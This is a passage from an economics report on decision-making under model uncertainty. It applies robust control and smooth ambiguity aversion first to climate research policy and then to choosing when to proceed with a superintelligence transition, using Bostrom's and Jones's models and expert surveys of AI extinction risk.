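The 2026 paper keeps the damage event, now between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming, and adds a possible breakthrough in fully clean technology that would end emissions and therefore further warming. Each year, the planner chooses how much to invest in ordinary capital, how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research into the clean technology. Research builds up a stock of knowledge, and the yearly chance of a breakthrough is proportional to that stock, starting at about 1.2% (calculated here).

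Welfare in this model is in units of log consumption, which gives θ a concrete meaning. At θ = 0.1, an event that permanently costs about 10% of consumption seems 2.7 times as likely as it does in the reference model. At θ = 0.05, it seems 7.4 times as likely. (The papers write ξ for this charge.)

| | Neutral | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
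| Emissions, billion tons of carbon | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Social cost of warming (neutral = 100) | 100 | 173 | 342 |
| Chance that the breakthrough comes before the damage news | 60% | 47% | 22% |

The last row gives the distorted chances. The more fearful planner is much more pessimistic about research yet spends five times as much on it.

Emissions fall by only 9% while the cost of warming more than triples, but the share of emissions that the planner cuts nearly doubles, from about 9% to 17% (calculated here from the roughly 10.2 billion tons the economy would emit with no abatement). In this model, the cost of cutting one more ton rises with the square of that share, so doubling the share makes the last ton about four times as expensive to cut.

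Barnett and colleagues also include only one fear at a time to find out which matters. The results below are for θ = 0.05.

| What the planner fears | Research, share of output | Social cost of warming (neutral = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 100 |
| Wrong climate model | 0.64% | 100 |
| Steeper damage | 0.71% | 109 |
| Lower productivity | 0.58% | 98 |
| Slower breakthrough | 2.23% | 244 |
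| All four | 3.34% | 342 |

Ambiguity about the climate, which most of the smooth-ambiguity studies examined, has almost no effect here, partly because the opponent barely changes the climate probabilities. The distorted average for warming per trillion tons of carbon is 1.95°C, up from 1.86°C. The opponent changes the damage probabilities more. If damage starts to steepen at 2°C, the average damage curve implies a loss of 20% at 3.5°C, and the distorted average implies 29% (calculated here). But without doubts about the breakthrough, doubts about damage have only a modest effect on policy.

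Much of the research response depends on the assumption that eliminating emissions without a breakthrough would cost half of all output, which makes a breakthrough extremely valuable. Barnett and colleagues also try a cost of 10%, the figure that Nordhaus's models use. Research spending then roughly doubles between the neutral planner and the one with θ = 0.05, from 0.31% to 0.64% of output, instead of increasing fivefold.

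Fear also leads the planner to spend much more on research before the news about damage arrives, and to react more strongly if the news is good. Just before the news, median spending is 1.6% of output for the neutral planner and 5.9% for the fearful one (θ = 0.05). Afterwards, the neutral planner's median rises to 2.2%, while the fearful planner's falls slightly, to 5.4%. When the news is good, the fearful planner can spend less than the neutral one, at 0.4% compared with 0.6% at the 10th percentile.

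### Why fear raises research and then lowers it

Barnett and colleagues explain why a cautious planner might still fund research with doubtful prospects. Fear has two opposing effects. It makes an early breakthrough seem less likely, which is a reason to spend less. But it also makes life without a breakthrough seem worse, and a breakthrough would remove the source of that fear, so the gain from success grows.

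Let $G$ be the gain in welfare from a breakthrough. Their equations imply that a planner values a small extra chance of it, per unit of probability, at

$$\theta\big(1-e^{-G/\theta}\big)$$

A neutral planner values it at $G$. For a fixed $G$, more fear lowers this value. But $G$ itself rises with fear, so the net effect could be an increase or a decrease.

The invented policy from the start of this section can serve as an example. Suppose the planner faces the gamble between 100 and 50 without a breakthrough, and gets 100 for certain with one.

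| θ | Gain from a breakthrough | Value of an extra chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |

As θ falls, the growing gain matters more at first. But the value can never exceed θ, so it must eventually fall as θ approaches zero. A planner with θ = 5 badly wants the breakthrough but has almost no faith in research, and would pay no more for research than a planner with no fear.

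The same reversal occurs in a simplified version of the 2026 model, without the damage event. The neutral planner spends 0.75% of output on research. This share rises to 2.83% at θ = 0.05 and 2.88% at θ = 0.01, then falls to 1.55% at θ = 0.007, which is still twice the neutral level. The reversal requires the planner to have extreme doubts about the model. Much of the model would be mathematically the same if the planner were averse to risk instead of doubtful about the model, and Barnett and colleagues equate θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05 with coefficients of relative risk aversion of 11 and 21. By the same conversion, θ = 0.007 corresponds to about 144 (calculated here).

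The reversal could still matter in practice. The formula depends only on the ratio of losses to θ, so if every loss were ten times as large, the reversal would occur at a θ ten times as high. When survival is at stake, the reversal could therefore occur with a much milder aversion to uncertainty.

Fear also reduces precaution when the planner doubts only the productivity of capital. This planner spends less on research than the neutral planner and emits very slightly more, 9.33 instead of 9.32 billion tons. The other fears, taken separately, have the opposite effect. This fits the results on smooth ambiguity, where the direction of the effect also depends on what the planner is unsure about.

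### Extreme aversion, consistency and learning

Jensen and Traeger attribute the large premia in robust-control studies to extreme aversion. That is a fair description of maxmin, but robust control with a finite θ can represent any degree of aversion between indifference and maxmin. The 2020 results require only distributions that are hard to tell apart. The 2026 results are harder to defend because their risk-aversion equivalents, 11 and 21, are far above the value of 2 that climate economists often use. Those numbers can be read as measuring doubt about the model rather than dislike of gambling, and the detection errors for economic growth support that reading. But the objection still applies to most of the effect, which comes from doubt about the breakthrough, a single event for which detection error offers almost no guidance.

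Another possible objection is that the policy may be inconsistent over time. If the opponent chose one distortion at the start, the planner might have reason to abandon the policy later, when different outcomes had become the most worrying. Barnett and colleagues avoid this by letting the opponent choose again at every moment, so the planner already accounts for later concerns when setting today's policy. However, the distorted probabilities then change with the state of the economy and the climate, which makes them hard to interpret as anyone's considered opinion. Barnett and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, a single worst-case distribution chosen at the start would justify the same policy.

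This kind of planner also prefers uncertainty to be resolved early, even when the information has no practical use. This preference alone could make a breakthrough attractive. Barnett and colleagues regard it as a side issue and admit that others may disagree. They point out that the preference can't be the whole explanation, since research falls again when fear becomes extreme.

The objection about learning has only a partial answer. The 2020 planner learns nothing about climate sensitivity or damage. Barnett and colleagues defend this by citing Roe and Baker's 2007 observation that the range of climate projections had hardly narrowed in 30 years despite better computers and more data. They accept that people might learn faster if the climate changed faster, but by then waiting for information would be costly. The later papers add the event that reveals the damage curve, but still give the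 144 climate models fixed, equal weights. Jensen and Traeger's planner learns gradually from data, but no planner in this work revises the model weights that way. The size of the robust-control premium with that kind of learning remains unknown.

### Choosing a date under robust control

The research planner can't choose when the breakthrough comes, but an appendix to the 2026 paper applies robust control to a problem in which an investor chooses when to act. The investor can pay a fixed cost once to claim a payoff that drifts upward but fluctuates, and waits to pay until the payoff reaches some threshold.

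Barnett and colleagues compare two versions of an investment decision. In one, the investor receives a lump sum, and all uncertainty ends that day. In the other, the investor receives a stream of income that keeps fluctuating afterwards. They scale the two payoffs so that an investor without fear values them equally and uses the same threshold for each. A more fearful investor accepts a lower threshold for the lump sum, and so tends to invest sooner, but requires a higher threshold for the stream and tends to invest later.

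Fear lowers the value of waiting in both versions, because the payoff might drift less favourably than the reference model predicts. Receiving the lump sum ends that worry, but it continues with the stream, so fear also lowers the value of the stream itself. Their equations imply that the lump-sum and stream thresholds always differ by exactly $\sigma^2/2\theta\delta$, where σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations and δ is the discount rate. With their numbers and mild fear, the lump-sum threshold falls by about 6.5 times as much as the stream threshold rises (the gap and the ratio are both derived here).

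Robust control can therefore favour either waiting or acting, depending on whether acting ends the uncertainty or leaves the investor exposed to it. The example is much simpler than the AI decision, because investing can't cause a catastrophe and an investor who waits faces no background hazard.

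## The AI transition as a timing problem

A planner who decides when to release superintelligence risks causing a catastrophe by acting and is in danger while waiting. The investor in the last example faced neither danger. The model below, built for this report, adds both and is otherwise as simple as possible.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the planner makes the transition after $T$ years. It fails with probability $q(T)=q_0e^{-gT}$, where $q_0$ is the transition risk today and $g$ is the pace at which safety work reduces it. Success is worth $W$ and failure is worth nothing. Waiting costs $r=\delta+m$ a year, where δ is the discount rate and $m$ is the background hazard. Seen from today, the plan is worth

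$$V(T)=W\,e^{-rT}\big(1-q_0e^{-gT}\big)$$

Another year of waiting adds about $gq$ to the chance of success, but it costs a share $r$ of what the planner can already expect, $(1-q)W$. The gain and the cost are equal when $gq=r(1-q)$, which gives

$$q^*=\frac{r}{g+r},\qquad T^*=\frac1g\ln\frac{q_0}{q^*}$$

The planner waits while the transition risk is above $q^*$ and goes ahead once it falls to $q^*$. If the risk starts below $q^*$, she goes ahead immediately.

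With $r=1\%$, $g=10\%$ and $q_0=30\%$, the acceptable risk $q^*$ is 9.1%, and the planner waits about 11.9 years. That plan is worth $0.81W$, compared with $0.70W$ for going ahead today.

The size of the prize does not affect when the planner goes ahead, because a disaster during the wait would lose the same prize as a failed transition. Today's risk affects how long she waits but not the risk she finally accepts. She waits longest, 12.5 years, when safety work proceeds at about 7% a year. At 2% a year, she goes ahead immediately because waiting achieves too little. At 50% a year, she waits only 5.5 years because the work is soon done.

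### What people already have

So far, life before the transition has had no value of its own. Let $A$ be the value of never making the transition, with the background hazard continuing. The stopping rule becomes

$$q^*=\frac{r}{g+r}\Big(1-\frac AW\Big)$$

If the present is worth a tenth as much as success, the acceptable risk falls from 9.1% to 8.2% and the wait grows by one year. If the present is worth half as much, the acceptable risk is 4.5% and the wait is 18.9 years. The planner never goes ahead if the present is worth at least as much as success ($A \ge W$).

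Failure could also be worse than nothing, for example if it led to lasting servitude or suffering rather than death. If failure is as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk is again half of 9.1% (derived here, with $A$ set back to zero).

### Bostrom's patients

Bostrom uses this kind of model, with the lives of people now alive as the prize. He takes what he calls a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people. They have about 40 years left on average, so he sets the background hazard at 2.5% a year. He assumes that after a successful transition, medicine would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

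He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Launching now raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. The stopping rule above gives the same limit when there is no safety progress, since $1-40/1400$ is about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Safety progress greatly lowers these limits. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk is about 19%, and if it removes 50%, about 3% (both calculated here from Bostrom's formula). The table shows his best waiting times under different assumptions, each added to the ones above it.

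| Assumptions | 10% progress: initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 1% progress: initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | None | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | None | None | 27.1 years |
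| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

With steady progress, the answers stay within a few years of each other. With slow progress, they depend heavily on the discount rate. A rate of 3% leaves the 1,400 years worth only 1.8 times the present 40, instead of 35 times (calculated here), so people have more to lose relative to what they might gain. (One published entry, for 1% progress and an initial risk of 95%, is 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

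The last row uses a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from research on how people value length of life. Climate economists often use a coefficient of 2 for consumption. The two coefficients measure attitudes to different things, but his finding that risk aversion has little effect applies only when the aversion is fairly mild.

People also differ in how long they can wait. If we leave out the value of life before the transition, someone with ten years left to live would accept a 50% risk at $g=10\%$, and someone with sixty years left would accept 14% (calculated here). Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would favor an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time left.

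### Hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress on safety. Before full artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

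In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. The best pause after its arrival is then about 9 months if today's risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50% and 2.2 years if it is 80%. A pause of 1.3 years appears often in his results because, under the stopping rule, the acceptable risk rises whenever safety work slows down. With his numbers but without diminishing returns to long life, the acceptable risk is about 3% during the first four months of the pause, 12% in the following year and 37% after that (calculated for this report). Many planners therefore find the risk too high until the fast period of safety work ends, at about 1.3 years, and acceptable immediately afterwards.

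If the planner can also bring AGI forward, the best policy in this scenario is to skip the five years entirely when today's risk is 50% or less, and then pause. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to pause has better support than the advice to hurry. A pause makes sense if researchers learn a lot from studying the real system, which is plausible. Hurrying also requires that early safety work progress slowly and that rushing not reduce the windfall. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, not by estimating them from data. At an initial risk of 80% in the same scenario, the planner gains nothing by hurrying.

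The pause would also be difficult to carry out. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause for as long as its lead allows, because such a pause ends by itself and needs no new enforcement system. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might cover the first burst of safety work but little of the year after it. He warns that government or international pauses could come too early, push development into secret or military programs, or become permanent. For these reasons, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

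The best length of pause also depends on ordinary mortality. If AGI were available today with a risk of 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If ordinary mortality also fell immediately to the level he expects after a successful transition, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Progress against ageing without AGI is therefore a reason to wait longer.

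### Killing some or risking all

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the catastrophe probability to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader on the forum where he posted the paper used this to object, with the example of a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet it has exactly the same value in the launch-or-never model as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The gamble is arguably worse, because the 3% who survive the first launch could have descendants and rebuild, which extinction would make impossible. Anyone who rejects the certain deaths and cares at all about future generations should then reject the gamble too.

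Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy. It isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and the later models add considerations that it omits. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, which counts against a deal that leaves a few people with very long lives and everyone else dead.

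The reader answered that the problem remains in the later models, only with smaller numbers, and this seems right. In the basic timing model, for example, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the optimal launch comes at a risk of 32%. Bostrom's moral distinctions may well be sound, but they depend on things other than expected years of life, and his models count little else. The objection therefore shows that a planner needs further moral premises before acting on the calculations, not that the calculations are mistaken.

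Other readers argued that the person-affecting premise settles the answer in advance, since existing people care about their children and humanity's future. Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the premise as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations.

Even a modest concern for future generations delays the best launch date considerably. With an initial risk of 50%, progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the best launch date for existing people is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, as one forum reader proposed, they could wait 19.6 years, and the risk would be 6% (calculated here from Bostrom's formula).

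### Counting future generations

If only humanity's survival matters, the background hazard includes extinction and permanent collapse but not ordinary deaths. Bostrom leaves this case for later work but cites a minimal model of it by Binder (2021), who weighs the risk of the transition against the risk that builds up while humanity waits. The stopping rule is the same as above, with no discounting and with $m$ as the yearly chance of extinction.

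The next table, calculated for this report, starts from a transition risk of 30% and leaves out the value of life before the transition. Each cell gives the acceptable risk and the wait.

| Cost of waiting per year | $g=2\%$ | $g=10\%$ | $g=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (extinction only) | 4.8%, 92 years | 1.0%, 34 years | 0.2%, 10 years |
| 1% (the main example) | 33%, no wait | 9.1%, 11.9 years | 2.0%, 5.5 years |
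| 2.5% (deaths of people now alive) | 56%, no wait | 20%, 4.1 years | 4.8%, 3.7 years |

At $g=10\%$, two planners who agree on every fact can differ twentyfold in the risk they accept, only because they count different losses. The 0.1% is illustrative, and a planner who thought engineered pandemics or nuclear war made extinction ten times as likely would be in the middle row even without discounting.

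The hazard may also change over time. According to Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then improve long-run survival even if it raised near-term risk. In the timing model, the hazard would therefore depend on what people do while they wait.

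### When the prize is consumption

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In his simple model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The model has no background hazard or safety progress, so the planner chooses how much AI to use rather than when to start.

She should continue as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 here. Jones puts this value at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less.

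How quickly it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, η.

| η | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and the planner shouldn't use the AI at all in any of the three cases.

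The large drop between η = 1 and η = 2 comes from bounded utility. As consumption rises, utility grows without limit when η = 1 (logarithmic utility) but approaches a ceiling when η is above 1. In Jones's model with η = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7. A planner offered immediate infinite consumption would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction (derived here).

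Bounded utility affects the timing problem through $A/W$. If success only makes people richer and doesn't change the hazard or discount rate, $A/W$ is at least 6/7. In the main example, the acceptable risk then falls from 9.1% to 1.3% or less, and the wait grows from 11.9 years to at least 31 years (derived here).

Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large existential risks can become worth taking even when utility is bounded, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This explains most of why his cautious results differ from Bostrom's. People who expect mainly wealth from superintelligence should accept much less risk than people who expect it to end ageing, even if both groups care only about people alive today.

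Jones also points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is probably the kind most likely to threaten humanity. So $W$ and $q_0$ may be high together, but the timing model treats them as separate numbers.

### Averages and unknown numbers

Jones calls his two yearly extinction risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. Bostrom reports results for wide ranges of risk and safety progress. Tables like these are useful, but each entry gives the best policy for known inputs, and a planner who doesn't know the inputs still has to pick one policy.

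Under expected utility, a planner who is unsure only of today's risk can use its average, because $V(T)$ is linear in $q_0$. Using the average doesn't work for the pace of safety work, $g$. Suppose $g$ is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, with the other numbers as in the main example. If the planner knew the pace, she would go ahead at once at 2% and wait 9.7 years at 18%. If she doesn't know it, her best choice is to wait 8.5 years, compared with 11.9 years if $g$ were certain to be 10%, the average (derived here).

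In Bostrom's safety-testing variant, the planner learns about the risk and can change the launch date in response. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a very risky system but are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Across eight scenarios, testing moves the average launch date by up to two years in either direction and raises expected utility by at most 3.6%. The planner is neutral to ambiguity because it averages over the seven possible risk levels.

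## What smooth ambiguity aversion implies for the transition date

Ambiguity aversion makes a planner wait longer if waiting helps most in the models where humanity's chances look worst, and go ahead sooner if waiting helps least in those models. Either can happen with AI, because the worst-looking models may be ones where the transition itself is dangerous, which favors waiting, or ones where the world is dangerous without it, which favors going sooner. The derivations and numbers below are this report's own, except where a source is named.

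### One unknown at a time

Let success be worth 1 and extinction 0, whether extinction comes from the transition or from some other disaster during the wait. If the planner waits $T$ years, her expected utility under a given model, and her gain from waiting a little longer, are

$$EU=e^{-rT}(1-q),\qquad EU'=e^{-rT}\big[(g+r)\,q-r\big],\qquad q=q_0e^{-gT}$$

The date $T$ takes the place of abatement in Millner and colleagues' Proposition 2, so the effect of ambiguity aversion on $T$ depends on whether $EU'$ is higher or lower in the models with low $EU$.

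Suppose the models differ only in today's transition risk, $q_0$. A higher $q_0$ lowers expected utility at every date and raises the gain from waiting, because safety work has more risk to remove. Expected utility and the gain from waiting are therefore anti-comonotonic across models, so ambiguity aversion delays the transition. Climate sensitivity works the same way, because precaution achieves most in the models where the danger is greatest.

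If the models differ in the background hazard $m$, the effect reverses, and ambiguity aversion makes the transition date earlier as long as $rT$ is below 1. Under this condition the models are comonotonic, because a higher hazard both lowers expected utility and increases the loss from each year of waiting. If the loss is 1% a year, the condition holds for the first hundred years.

Disagreement about the pace of safety work, $g$, can lead an ambiguity-averse planner to choose an earlier or a later transition. Slower progress lowers expected utility at any date after today, so she gives more weight to the slow model. Another year of waiting is worth less in that model while the transition date $T$ is below $1/(g+r)$, and worth more after that, because the fast model has already removed most of the risk. Ambiguity aversion therefore brings the transition forward if she would otherwise have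 waited less than $1/(g+r)$ years, and delays it if she would have waited longer. With $g=10\%$ and $r=1\%$, the changeover comes at 9.1 years, and the best date is later than that if today's risk is above about 23%.

The table gives the best waiting time in years when two models are equally likely. Except where a row lists a different value, today's risk is 30%, safety work reduces risk at 10% a year, the background hazard is 1% a year and there is no discounting.

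| What the models disagree about | Neutral | ξ = 1 | ξ = 10 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's risk: 10% or 50% | 11.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 17.0 |
| Background hazard: 0.2% or 1.8% | 12.7 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Pace: 2% or 18% | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Pace: 5% or 15%, with today's risk at 80% | 22.5 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| Risk and hazard together: 10% and 0.2%, or 50% and 1.8% | 12.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

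The maxmin planner in the third row doesn't wait, because her worst model is the one with slow progress, where waiting isn't worth the danger. In the last row, the same model has poor outcomes for both the transition and the rest of the world. The two effects nearly cancel, and even extreme aversion moves the date by only about seven months.

Proposition 2 requires that each further year of waiting add less expected utility than the one before. In the timing model, this condition fails once the transition risk drops below $(r/(g+r))^2$, or 0.8% in the main example. By then little risk is left for safety work to remove, and expected utility falls more and more slowly with further waiting. The planner would normally have gone ahead long before, at a risk of 9.1%. But some forecasters put today's risk below 0.8%, and in their models the condition fails from the start, so the proposition must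 be extended to cover this case.

The result about today's risk holds without the requirement. At every date before the neutral planner's best date, the average gain from waiting another year is positive. The averse planner shifts weight toward the models with larger gains, so her average is positive too and she keeps waiting. The same argument with the signs reversed covers comonotonic models, provided that, after the neutral planner's best date, the models stay comonotonic and the neutral planner's expected utility keeps falling.

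### How far the date moves

Knowing the direction for each unknown doesn't tell us which effect is larger when several are in dispute at once. Let $v$ be the standard deviation of an unknown across models, divided by its mean. For small disagreements and no discounting, the best date moves by approximately

$$\Delta T_{q_0}\approx \xi v^2\,\frac{r}{g^2},\qquad \Delta T_m\approx-\xi v^2\,\frac{rT}{g+r},\qquad \Delta T_g\approx \xi v^2\,\frac{rT}{g+r}\big[(g+r)T-1\big]$$

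In the main example, with $\xi=1$ and $v=1$, ambiguity about today's risk delays the transition by 1.0 year, ambiguity about the background hazard advances it by 1.1 years, and ambiguity about the pace of safety work delays it by 0.3 years. The effects of equal relative disagreement about the risk and the hazard would almost cancel out.

All three shifts shrink as $r$ falls, provided the other parameters stay within a reasonable range. When $r$ is low, a planner loses little by waiting and so goes ahead only once the risk is very low under every model, at which point the models' risk estimates differ little.

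### Two choices that reverse

A planner may not have a free choice of date. Suppose she must either go ahead now or wait about a decade, and φ is the logarithm (ξ = 1). In the first example, waiting cuts the transition risk from 25% to 10% under both models, but the chance of losing everything during the wait is 2% under one model and 30% under the other. In the second example, this chance is 22% under both models, roughly Bostrom's 2.5% a year compounded over ten years. The transition risk is 5% or 55% now, depending on the model, and 5% or 20% after the wait.

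| Example and choice | Success under model 1 | Success under model 2 | Value to neutral planner | Value to averse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown hazard: go now | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** |
| Unknown hazard: wait | 0.882 | 0.63 | **0.756** | 0.745 |
| Unknown risk: go now | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.65 |
| Unknown risk: wait | 0.741 | 0.624 | 0.68 | **0.68** |

In the first example, the ambiguity-neutral planner waits and the ambiguity-averse planner goes ahead. In the second, their choices are reversed. In both, the averse planner chooses the option whose outcomes differ less between models. Going ahead removes that difference in the first example because the risk is known to be 25%. Waiting reduces it in the second because safety work helps far more if the pessimists are right.

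Either reversal requires little aversion. A ξ of about 0.6 is enough in the first example and 0.4 in the second, both far below the 5 to 10 that Gollier and Gierlinger fitted to laboratory choices. But I chose numbers that leave the neutral planner close to indifferent. If waiting cut the transition risk in the first example to 5% instead of 10%, the averse planner with ξ = 1 would also wait.

### Large hazards and the ambiguity multiplier

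Lemoine and Traeger's ambiguity multiplier falls below one when the hazard is large. Yearly climate hazards are too small for this to happen, but many estimates of AI risk are large enough.

Suppose a catastrophe reduces welfare to 1% of what it would otherwise have been ($V_0=1$, $V_1=0.01$), and φ is the logarithm. The multiplier is 2.9 at a hazard of 10% and 1.5 at 25%. It falls below one at about 33% and is 0.47 at 50%. With ξ = 10, it falls below one at a hazard of 0.2%.

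The multiplier applies only when the planner gives up present consumption to delay the transition, so it does not imply that a very worried planner should care less about reducing AI risk, at least when choosing the date. In Lemoine and Traeger's equation, this year's utility is outside φ, so the planner gives up something certain today to improve an uncertain future. A government that taxes people to fund safety research, or forgoes a year of AI-driven growth, is in roughly this position. In the timing model, delay means accepting more background hazard, which threatens the same future the planner is trying to protect, so φ applies to both the benefit and the harm of delay.

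We can see the difference by applying φ directly to survival and extinction, as Lemoine and Traeger apply it to crossing and not crossing a threshold. Without discounting, every date is then a gamble between the same two outcomes, so planners choose the date with the best chance of survival, however ambiguity-averse they are. Ambiguity aversion can move the date only if the planner keeps the models separate and the models give different chances of survival.

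Lemoine and Traeger's explanation of the multiplier also fits a catastrophe that people survive better than it fits extinction. They say that a planner facing a large hazard that is costly to reduce may prefer to carry wealth into the world after the threshold, but after extinction there would be nobody to use that wealth.

### What the experts disagree about

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the previous round. The mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth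 of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

Estimates vary even more with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a question adapted from the 2023 round of that survey. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. However, the audience was self-selected, and the wording and answer format differed slightly between the two surveys.

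The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to bring the two camps together. The 22 participants were either domain experts worried about AI or sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

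Some AI experts say nobody knows the odds that AI will kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of this within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% over the same period.

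In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained in microbiology, doubts the proposed route of an AI-designed virus because so many steps in making one would have to go right. His doubt is a reason to lower the risk estimate. A planner who accepts Khlaaf's objection has reason not to trust any single estimate, and so faces ambiguity in the strict sense.

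These numbers differ from $q_0$, the risk of going ahead today, because they are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe given whatever safety work people do first. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042. If an answer of 10% describes a transition in that year, today's risk would be about 14% if safety work removes risk at 2% a year, and about 50% at 10% a year.

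Whether ambiguity about the pace makes the transition date earlier or later also depends on which number people agree on. Suppose everyone accepts the 10% for 2042 and disagrees only about how fast the risk will fall until then. Whoever expects fast progress must then believe that going ahead early is very dangerous. The models become anti-comonotonic at every date before 2042, so ambiguity about the pace gives a later date, even where the earlier result gave an earlier one.

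The best recent evidence on the background hazard is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their answers depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

| Median expert, by 2100 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
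|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe related to AI | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | about 30% | 67% |
| Implied chance from other causes | about 5% | about 5% |

The last row comes to about 0.07% a year. This figure is rough, because subtracting one median from another gives only an approximate result. Extinction requires far more than the death of a tenth of humanity, so its yearly hazard should be lower still.

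Medians also hide how much the experts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the non-AI dangers were large in their own right. If the first group is right, a world that delays superintelligence may still face growing danger from less capable systems. Bostrom shares part of this worry. He suggests that near-AGI systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help trigger a major war, and he thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be an increase. If the same experts who fear the transition also warn a planner about these dangers, the planner is in the last row of the first table, where the two effects cancel.

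The transition risk is therefore the unknown with the widest documented disagreement. The pace of safety work may be even more uncertain, but the surveys here contain no estimates of it.

The most disputed unknown doesn't necessarily decide the date. A planner who counts only extinction waits about 27 years if the background hazard is 0.07% a year, the transition risk is 10% and safety progress is 10% a year. For equal relative disagreement, ambiguity about the hazard brings her date forward 2.6 times as much as ambiguity about the risk pushes it back, so the two balance only if relative disagreement about the risk is about 1.6 times as wide. Given the surveys, it probably is wider, but by less than a factor of 170 might suggest, because two equally likely models can't have a $v$ above 1, however far apart their estimates are.

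The effects are also small in absolute terms. If the planner thinks today's risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, and faces a known hazard of 0.1% a year, she waits 23.2 years when ambiguity-neutral and 24.0 years with ξ = 10. Even a maxmin planner waits only 30 years.

### When the background hazard is ordinary mortality

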